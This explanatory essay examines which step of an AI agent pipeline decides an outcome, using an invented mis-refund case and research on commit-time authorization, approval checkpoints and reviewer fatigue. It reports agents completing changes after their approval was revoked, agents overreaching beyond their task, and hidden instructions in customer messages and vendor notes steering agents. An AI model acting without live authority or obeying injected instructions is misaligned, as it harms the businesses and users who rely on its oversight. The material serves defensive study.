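# Which step of an AI agent pipeline decides the outcome

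## How an agent pipeline turns a request into an outcome

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. A chatbot only writes answers for a person to act on, while an agent can itself change a file, email a customer or refund a card payment. Companies rarely let an agent act entirely alone, so it usually sits inside a pipeline, the whole chain from a request to its outcome, which includes other models, tools, outside services and people who approve or reject its actions. There are at least five serious answers to the question of which step decided a bad outcome, and they point to different steps.

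### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles a long text for the model that contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the inputs each one takes, and the user's request. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given inputs (for example, to print the contents of a file). The harness runs the function, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

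The model in an agent pipeline only writes text, including requests for actions. Other software must always carry out a request before it can have an effect (a change outside the model, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file), and that software can reject the request. Engineers can put a gate at this point, which is a check that can stop a step before it runs. A gate might be a person, another model or a fixed rule.

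The growing text matters too, because it contains most of the model's information about the task. An early false entry stays in the text, and later choices build on it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a supply chain example in which a model makes up an inventory figure and later steps order far too much stock, or too little.

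To the user, the loop looks more like delegation. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it makes an unscripted decision to stop and ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

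### The other parts of the pipeline

Many agents start with a plan. In Codex, updating the plan is a tool call, so the plan becomes more text in the record, and the model can depart from it. IMDA lists drifting from an earlier plan among the ways agents fail. A plan is still useful because a person can review it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that presents the whole plan and waits for approval before acting. Anthropic introduced it because users sometimes stop paying attention when a task involves dozens of separate permission requests.

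Bigger tasks may involve several agents. An orchestrator divides up the task, hands parts of it to subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) recommends this pattern for tasks whose parts can't be predicted, such as a code change that could affect an unknown number of files. According to IMDA, an orchestrator can call a subagent just as it would call a tool. As a result, the orchestrator may receive only the subagent's answer and not the work behind it, which leaves it little evidence for spotting a mistake.

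A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can run code without affecting any other system. It's good protection, but it only covers what is inside it. The sandbox Bolin describes covers Codex's own command-line tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A tool that issues refunds can't work in a sandbox because it has to reach the payment service.

Permissions come in two forms. An approval is a yes or no from a person or an automated reviewer to a particular plan or action. A grant is a recorded permission that covers stated effects, either once or as a standing rule. In Claude's apps, a user can grant the agent standing permission to read a calendar and still require approval before it sends each invitation.

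The trace is the recorded sequence of a run's steps, along with any saved inputs and outputs. It can differ from the text the model works from. For example, when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces that text with a shorter version, so anyone who wants the full history has to store it separately.

### A refund that goes wrong

In 2024, Anthropic named customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, and it thought software could handle actions such as issuing refunds. In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer, Dana Reed, writes that a $40 order arrived broken and asks for a refund.

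- **Step 0.** Weeks earlier, an administrator at the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to $500.
- **Step 1.** The orchestrator asks a subagent to find the order. The subagent returns the wrong customer's order: a $420 coffee machine that belongs to Dana Reid.
- **Step 2.** The orchestrator reads the complaint and the order, and chooses to refund $420.
- **Step 3.** A reviewer sees the order number, the amount and the words "arrived broken", and approves.
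- **Step 4.** The agent calls the refund tool with Reid's order number.
- **Step 5.** The payment service posts the refund, and $420 goes to Reid's card.
- **Step 6.** A confirmation email goes out to Reid, who never complained about anything.

The shop has lost $420 and Reed is still waiting, but it's hard to fault any step after step 1. A refund was a sensible response to the complaint and order the orchestrator had. The amount was under the limit, the reviewer approved what was on the screen, and the payment service carried out the call it received.

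The order of the steps is partly a design choice. Here the approval comes before the call reaches the payment service. OpenAI's developer guide uses the same order. The model can request a sensitive action, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. A payment service can also hold a request itself. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* covers requests that carry a key marked as belonging to an agent. If such a request triggers one of the business's approval rules, Stripe returns an error and automatically submits the request for review. In a shop with that arrangement, step 3 would come after step 4.

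Steps 5 and 6 have separate effects, so stopping the email would not affect the money. Each step therefore has its own commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold that step's effect.

### How much a person is involved

The reviewer in this story sees every refund and nothing else. That is one setting among several. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, and the same refund would go differently under each:

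- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action. The reviewer would have to approve the search for the order as well, though a yes to a search is no check on what the search brings back.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. This is the closest match to the shop.
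- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for example a payment above a set amount. If the shop set that amount at $450, nobody would look at Reid's refund before it went out.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval. Someone may audit its actions afterwards, and perhaps find the $420 then.

The list draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA leaves out the consultant, who gives the agent feedback and direction but may have no way to take over the work. IMDA also changes the lowest level. In the paper, an operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help, which is much more than approving its actions one at a time. CNA's *Singapore government running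 trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, so the Singapore list may change.

Feng and colleagues' main argument is that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. IMDA also separates autonomy from what it calls action-space, the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. The shop could narrow the agent's action-space by cutting the limit in step 0 from $500 to $50 and leaving the reviewer's job as it is, or increase its autonomy by keeping the limit and dropping the reviewer.

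Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026, which Claude classified. In about 80% of the calls, the agent seemed to be working under at least one safeguard, and in 73% a person seemed to be involved somehow. Just 0.8% of the calls looked impossible to undo. These figures are probably reassuring about single calls. However, Anthropic could only look at each call in isolation, not at the run it belonged to, so the search in step 1 would count as a harmless lookup.

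### Four meanings of "decision"

It is hard to say who decided on the refund, partly because "decided" can mean at least four different things, which in this case happen at four different steps.

To "decide" can mean to choose an action, as the orchestrator does in step 2 when it picks a refund over, for example, a replacement or a question to the customer. OpenAI's guide uses the word this way in saying that the model can "decide" that an action is needed while the run waits for a person.

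Deciding the outcome can mean authorizing the action, which the reviewer does at step 3. The grant at step 0 is also an authorization, but a general one. It permitted refunds up to $500 and had nothing in it about Reid.

Deciding the outcome can mean making the action take effect, which only happens at step 5. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, treats choosing, authorizing and taking effect as separate events that can happen at different times. An agent may read an approval, prepare its request and act after somebody has withdrawn the approval. If the system doesn't check the approval again, the action still goes through.

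Deciding the outcome can also mean being answerable for it, which the Singapore government says software cannot be. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) quotes Jasmin Lau, a minister, in Parliament: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Lau treated what an agent may do and who is accountable for it as separate questions. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. Here that is primarily the shop, which took on the responsibility at step 0, when its administrator authorised the agent to pay out money. The reviewer may also share the responsibility, though how much is open to argument.

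Step 1 appears under none of the four, because the subagent only looked up an order. It didn't choose a refund, authorize one or move any money, and nobody would hold it responsible for the result. Yet if it had returned Reed's order, the same orchestrator, reviewer and payment service would very likely have produced the right refund.

### Five answers, and what depends on them

Each of the five views picks out a different moment in the story:

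- Nothing is decided until the effect becomes permanent, so the deciding step is the posting of the refund at step 5.
- The reviewer could have said no at step 3 and said yes, so the approval decided it.
- Replaying the run with the right order at step 1 would have turned the failure into a success, so the outcome was settled there.
- The model had already settled on a refund in its internal computation before it wrote out the choice at step 2, so the decision lies inside the model.
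- The administrator made every refund up to $500 possible at step 0, and everyone afterwards was using a power that somebody else had handed out.

To prevent bad refunds, a shop could add a check at step 5 that each refund matches an approval. This would stop a refund nobody approved, but not Reid's, because the reviewer approved exactly that refund. Comparing the name on the order with the name on the complaint right after step 1 would have caught Reid's refund, but it wouldn't stop an agent that has the right order from refunding it twice.

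Logs raise the same problem, because a log of approvals and payments would show an ordinary refund that was under the limit, approved and paid. The mistake is visible only in a trace that includes both the subagent's answer and Reed's original message. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the toolkit covers how an agent reached its outcome, including the information it accessed and the decisions it made, as well as whether the outcome was right.

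Who is at fault also depends on which step decided the outcome. If step 3 did, the fault lies with a reviewer who had only an order number, an amount and two words of complaint to go on, whereas if step 0 did, it lies with an administrator who had never heard of either customer.

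## The view that nothing is decided until the effect is permanent

Suppose the reviewer at the shop approves the $420 refund, notices a few seconds later that the order belongs to Reid, not Reed, and withdraws the approval. If the payment service hasn't posted the refund yet, and software checks the approval again before the money moves, Reid gets nothing, so neither the orchestrator's choice of the refund nor the reviewer's initial approval decided the outcome.

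The case for placing the decision at the commit point is that everything before it is an intention or a permission, which people can still change. Withdrawing either after that point has no effect. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe how revoking access prevents less as an operation goes on. Revoking access to a data source stops future reads, but the agent keeps whatever it has already copied. Once the agent has submitted a request, cancelling the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request, because only the receiving service can stop it. Once information has reached its recipient, nobody can recall it.

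On this view, an approval is only evidence that the system may act, and it can go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an $8,000 order that receives a permit after a compliance check. If the approval is later withdrawn, the system can create a new version of its authorization record, and the check at the moment of effect must then reject any permit tied to the old version. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) covers calls already on their way when the revocation arrives. The system must either settle the order of events before the effect happens or check the call again at the moment of effect.

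### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers have long called the underlying problem time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition has changed. In the shop, a subagent might correctly confirm that nobody has refunded an order. While the orchestrator is writing its next step, a clerk refunds the customer over the phone, and then the agent refunds the order again.

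Agents are prone to acting on outdated information because the model has to read one result and write the next request before the next call can run. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two such calls in a simulated Slack workspace. They also reviewed 66 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark by hand and judged that in 56 of them a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. That figure counts opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Merging the two calls into one tool, with no model turn in between, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. An automatic detector caught at most a quarter of the risky sequences, and all the defences together lowered the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

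*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only two papers on this race condition in agents. One was Lilienthal and Hong's. The other showed it in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

A shorter gap between the check and the effect makes bad timing rarer, but ruling it out requires making them one indivisible operation. A database does this when it locks a record, checks it, changes it and only then releases the lock. People who hold this view therefore want the check inside the service that makes the effect permanent, not in the agent or the harness.

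### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, called commit-time authorization, spells out what such a check has to establish. At the moment it applies an effect, the service must have at least one complete and current justification for exactly that effect. A justification has five slots:

- **Grant.** Somebody with the right to do so has permitted this effect, and the permission is still live. In the shop, this is the reviewer's yes to a $420 refund on Reid's order.
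- **Premise.** The outside facts behind the permission still hold, for example that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.
- **Dependency.** Whatever had to finish first has finished, such as a fraud check or a second reviewer's approval.
- **Binding.** The request in front of the service matches the permission in its target, operation and contents. A yes to refunding one order is no use for refunding another.
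- **Eligibility.** The route the request came by is still open. If the orchestrator has cancelled a subagent's branch of the work, a late request from that branch fails.

A policy must include the grant and the binding, but it can leave out any premise, dependency or eligibility slot that doesn't apply.

These facts usually belong to different owners. The approval service has the approvals, the order database has the orders, and the orchestrator knows which subagents are still at work. Each owner signs its own claim and labels it with the justification it belongs to. The agent can pass along the label but can't write or alter a claim. Santos-Grueiro then defines a valid justification like this, in slightly simplified notation:

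> Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b) ∧ Eligible(e)

Here x is the true state of the world together with the exact effect, J is the justification, and ∧ means "and". The letters g, P, O, b and e stand for the contents of the five slots, and the last five conditions are the tests on them. The first three conditions concern the paperwork. Every required slot has exactly one entry (Shape), each claim comes from a party entitled to make it (Trusted), and all the claims carry the label J (Coherent). The service may apply the effect if

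> ∃ J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

or in words, if at least one of the justifications C that came with the request is valid. One is enough. If two managers approve a refund and one changes their mind, the other's approval still counts.

Without the Coherent condition, the check can pass something nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro's example is a change to a support ticket. The owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but never revokes approval 3.

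Now an agent asks to make the change. A slot-by-slot check requires a live grant and a current premise. Approval 3 is live, and the claim that came with approval 4 correctly gives the version as 8. Both claims are genuine and current, so the check allows the change. But approval 3 was for an earlier form of the ticket, and the owner withdrew approval 4, so the change at version 8 has no live approval. Coherent blocks it because the two claims carry different labels.

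Santos-Grueiro proved the general result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the owners sign honestly, no two justifications share a label, and the policy requires a premise, then every accepted justification contains a live grant given at the current version. Mixed approvals of this kind have so far appeared only in constructed cases, so it's hard to say how much the problem matters in practice.

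### Evidence from products and models

Failures of the other slots are easier to find. Santos-Grueiro searched the published security advisories of the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent framework OpenClaw, and found 17 that met criteria set in advance. In five, an approval stayed in force after what it covered had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote the script, and OpenClaw ran the new version. In the other twelve, nothing changed between approval and action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. In one, OpenClaw displayed a command for approval with some of its arguments missing, then ran the full command.

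The gap between check and use explains fewer than a third of the 17 cases. Most were mismatches from the start. A commit check with a binding slot would catch them, but a better approval screen might too. In seven cases, the vendor's fix changed what the approver saw or what the approval recorded. Thirteen of the 17 cases come from OpenClaw, so the collection shows that these failures happen but is weak evidence of how often.

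The larger experiment tested whether agents notice on their own that they have lost authority. Five models worked through 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record. Their instructions said to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent either got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

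| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

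The first column is partly unsurprising because in many of those runs the agent had no way to find out about the change. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the ordinary tools for reading records, and the four models with full results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14. The status tool helped only models that used it, and GPT was the only model that looked up the status after the change in more than half of its runs (34 of 36).

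Stronger models mostly obey notices, but notices aren't enough because the change can come after the agent last looks. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, lets a person approve a pending call and then runs it without going back to the model. Santos-Grueiro put 28 writes through this route after the owner had changed something, and all 28 took effect without authority. The same failure can happen without an outside change. All five models sent two edits to the same ticket in one message, and the reviewer approved both at version 7. The first edit created version 8, which made the second approval stale, but LangChain still applied the second edit.

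In another test, agents fixed bugs in real software and published the result. After the agent had read its permission to publish to production, the owner withdrew that permission without telling it. With GPT, Fable and Sonnet, a publishing service that checked only whether the code and target were unchanged allowed all twelve releases that no longer had permission. The code passed its tests in all twelve cases. The service allowed none of these releases when it also checked the permission in the same operation as the write.

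Those two totals follow almost automatically from the design, because a service that never checks grants can't refuse a request for lacking one. The agents' behavior is more informative. None of them looked up the status before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to a separately approved staging server in eleven cases and stopped in one, so the refusal didn't disrupt the work. Ordinary scoring would also have missed the problem. On three customer service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark, the official scorer gave full marks for changes made after a revocation, because it only compares the final database with the correct one.

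### What the check costs

Santos-Grueiro's monitor causes little delay. It added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. However, the comparison was with a simpler program that made the same checks, so a fairer estimate of the added delay for a company with no commit check is a large part of the roughly 50 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the seconds a model takes to write a request.

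Refusals are probably a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen failed because the first change made their approvals stale. If a policy ties an approval to the whole record, the service refuses even when the only edit was to a field nobody had read. A shop with this policy would have to approve a refund again whenever a clerk added a note to the order.

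The approval and the money sometimes belong to different services, as they do in the shop, and the payment service can't lock the shop's approval database while it posts a refund. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact effect that expires after a short time. The approval service issues the reservation and the payment service uses it. If the reviewer changes their mind in between, the reservation still works until it expires, so the outcome no longer depends on the reviewer even though the money hasn't moved. The view can accommodate this if it allows that an outcome may be decided slightly before the commit point, by no more than the lifetime of a reservation.

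### Holding effects back until the whole task is visible

A check at the commit point can use only the information it receives, and a single call often contains very little. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to the team. Reading the logs is necessary and messaging the team is expected, so the leak is visible only in the sequence of steps that connects them.

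Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, an idea from databases in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. First, while the agent works, its file changes go to a shadow copy that only the agent can see, and its messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results came from which earlier ones, so the summary keeps its link to the logs. Next, it checks the task as a whole. Finally it either makes the file changes real and releases the outbox, or throws everything away. The rule for committing a task T is:

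> commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T may commit only if it is valid under Cₜ (the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the system's policy), the external effects E are still waiting, and the system can still undo the local writes W and deletions D. Cordon moves the commit point to the end of the task, so the final check can draw on the whole history, which considerably strengthens the case for the commit point.

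Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a hidden risk. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The same team built the workflows and the rules, so the result is good evidence that Cordon can detect such paths, but weaker evidence about risks nobody wrote a rule for. Average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every risky action was approved, and fell to 23.6 seconds when every one was refused, because those runs ended early.

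Some effects can't wait in an outbox. A travel agent, for example, needs the hotel's confirmation before it can plan around the booking. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts effects into three kinds. Reversible ones, such as a hotel booking, happen at once, and the system cancels them if the task fails. Bufferable ones, such as writes to a local file, wait. Irreversible ones, such as emails and money transfers, stay behind a gate until the end. In 500 trials with an email that should never have gone out, the gate released none, while a system that relied on undoing effects afterwards sent 400. When the experimenters labelled the email as the wrong kind of effect, 300 went out.

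Atomix also shows that "permanent" is ambiguous when an effect can be undone. The hotel booking exists from the moment of the call, and what Atomix calls the commit, at the end of the task, only accepts the booking as final. But the system could only have withheld the booking before the call, so the booking's commit point came much earlier. Anyone who holds this view has to choose which of the two moments makes such an effect permanent.

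A system can hold an effect back and still release it without anyone's permission. Santos-Grueiro ran Atomix with and without a check on approvals. Without the check, six of the ten publications that met all of Atomix's conditions for release had no valid approval.

### Two other kinds of check

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, proposes a more compact version of the commit check. When the system first permits an action, it issues a single-use code computed from the exact action and a summary of the facts that justified it, such as who is acting, on whose authority and under which version of the policy. At the commit point, the service recomputes the summary from current facts and compares it with the original.

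Shu tested this on 10,302 proposed actions, 4,403 of which had become invalid after simulated changes. The full check stopped every invalid action and let through every valid one. A check that ran only at the start let through all the invalid actions, one that compared only the action let through 61%, and one that compared only the authority let through 39%. These results support Santos-Grueiro's rule that every policy needs both a grant and a binding.

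Shu then ran the check on the test suite for someone else's system, CONTINUITY, and 25% of 2,560 attacks got through. Most of those attacks depended on facts that the summary left out, such as where a piece of data came from. CONTINUITY stopped them all. Shu concludes that the check is only as good as the list of facts it covers. The same applies to commit-time authorization, whose guarantee excludes any fact the policy omits.

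A simpler approach applies fixed rules before each tool call and doesn't review the decision later. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which intercepts each call and compares it with a written policy. Its refund policy denies a call if the amount is above a limit, the currency isn't supported or the reason code isn't on a list. The check doesn't use a model, so a cleverly worded message can't change how the rules are applied. The median delay is 53 milliseconds.

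In a public contest, people tried to persuade a banking agent to make transfers it shouldn't. Under a permissive policy 74.6% of attempts succeeded, and under the strictest one none of 879 did. The second result is unsurprising, because the strictest policy had no capabilities and a limit of $0, according to Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the system. The contest shows that the model's own judgement was a poor barrier and that nobody found a way around the rules, but it doesn't show how well the rules separate good transfers from bad ones when both are possible.

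These rules also run too early to close the gap between check and use, because an approval can lapse after the call has left the agent. They check each call separately, so a series of small transfers can add up to an amount they would block as a single transfer. Uchibeke lists this as a limitation and plans rules that keep a running total.

### What a perfect check would still let through

The original refund case, in which the reviewer never has second thoughts, is a harder test for the view. The refund matches its approval, nobody has already refunded Reid's coffee machine, nothing else has to finish first, and nobody has cancelled any branch of the work. All five slots pass, and the wrong refund goes out with full authorization.

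The shop could make matching names a premise, and a commit check is a good place to enforce it, but commit-time authorization doesn't help anyone think of that rule. Santos-Grueiro explicitly leaves out the choice among authorized effects, and Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to the user to write any check on whether an action makes sense. Cordon would at least have logged that the refund came from the subagent's lookup, which such a rule could use, but none of its nine built-in conditions covers whether a record is the right one.

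Some effects also happen too early for a check at the end to stop them. If the agent sends Reed's complaint to an outside service for analysis, that service has the text as soon as the request arrives, whatever happens to the refund, so that request would need its own gate. Mohammadi and colleagues' system releases irreversible effects one after the other, so if the second fails, the first has already happened. With the usual payment and email services, no software on the agent's side can prevent this, and the shop could always end up with a refund and no confirmation, or the reverse.

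The strongest objection to this view comes from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which looks for the cause of a failure by rerunning the agent from different steps. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. Shah calls blaming the step that made the call "a category error", because the call follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier.

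This seems right as an explanation of why that agent went wrong. Someone repairing it should look at the message and how the model handled it, and will learn almost nothing from the payment service. But Shah is explaining a failure, while Santos-Grueiro is trying to prevent one, and the best place to prevent a failure may not be where it began.

The call is also less mechanical than Shah suggests, because it leads to a refund only if the service accepts it. In the publishing test, three models sent production releases that had lost their approval, and the publishing service's check alone determined whether those releases went out. The commit point affected the outcome there, by Shah's own standard of whether changing one thing changes the result.

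A check at the commit point makes no such difference to Reid's refund, since even a flawless one lets the payment through. The view is therefore strongest as a claim about prevention. Somebody can still stop the effect until the commit point, and a system that doesn't check there will sometimes act on permission it no longer has. As a claim about what decided the outcome, the view holds when the problem was a lack of authority to act, but not when everyone had the authority and the facts were wrong.

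## The view that the approver decides

On this view, the reviewer decides at step 3 whether to approve Reid's refund, and the payment service only enforces that decision when it checks for an approval at the commit point.

The approval is more explicit than anything else in the run. The reviewer answers a question about one particular refund, whereas the subagent at step 1 only returns a record. The approval also has a date and a name, so the shop can look up who agreed to what. Above all, the reviewer can refuse, which cancels the orchestrator's choice at step 2 and stops the payment.

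The argument for this view is mostly that the approver can refuse. An approver who would never refuse only passes requests along, so the view depends on whether approvers turn down the requests they should.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

IMDA advises companies to define checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval. These include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. They also include unusual behavior, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount. A refund is a payment, so the shop has put its reviewer where IMDA recommends one.

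Under the framework, an approval request should also be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A yes or no is enough for a simple action, but a person reviewing a plan may do better to edit it. A company can require a written reason for high-risk decisions. If the approver is unreachable, the system should deny the action by default.

One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without approval, and an approval to edit them lasts for one session. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language.

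IMDA doesn't assume that any of this will keep working, so it tells companies to audit their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they answer. Few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and fast answers may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the machine. Both measures are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a very reliable agent would also produce few rejections. A more direct test is to mix a bad request in with ordinary ones and see whether the reviewer stops it.

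### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran that test on Claude Code and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

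The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode let through. Both caught 137 commands, and both missed 110.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, though people who click quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often. Fatigue can't explain most of the low overall refusal rate, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

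There are good reasons to think 13.6% is too low for people at work. The testers were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, so a disastrous command would have had no consequences for them. Someone who would be held responsible for deleting a production database has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default.

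The study also measured only how many dangerous commands reviewers caught, not how many safe ones they refused. A reviewer who refused every prompt would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands and been useless. Still, people at work would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode's 89%.

Anthropic also studied real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did something the user hadn't explicitly requested that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

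Human reviewers did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, another had a model review them, and a third wrote their own rules in advance for things like spending and deleting. The rule-writing group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer.

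In Yan's study, people judging each action did slightly better than the model, by about six points, but in Anthropic's they did far worse. Yan's tasks were everyday ones such as email and purchases, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts, which probably helped.

The group with its own rules did badly mostly because of its approvals. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the choice back to them during the run. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Some of those people may have liked what the agent offered to do. Yan counts an action as overreach if it was outside the original request, so an approval could reflect what the person wanted and still count as a failure.

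### What the approver can see

Interviews and incident reports help explain why people approve so often. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure, so it could be a mistake to design a product that treats it as growing trust.

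*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

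A reviewer who has only the command can't always tell what it will do, however carefully they read it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting old build files and recompiling a program. A file in the project determines what it deletes. In one of the paper's two workspaces, it removes a build folder. In the other, the same command removes the source code and the project's entire history.

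Sometimes the information the approver lacks is in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only" from some supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request is wrong only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent copied several steps earlier.

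Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
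| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen added no facts, but it connected the earlier steps to the pending one in a single statement. That may have helped, although the adjusted difference could be anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People approved far fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the short description, though they took more than twice as long. The study was small and exploratory, but this result is a reason for some caution about IMDA's advice to keep logs out of approval requests.

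The shop's reviewer had a screen similar to the second of these, showing Reed's original message about a $40 order next to the request to refund $420. Even a slightly attentive reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping the refund.

Wu and colleagues propose running a command before approving it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records what the command does. Caper then summarizes the consequences in a short report, including changed files and attempts to connect to the internet. A model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the changes stay, and if it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

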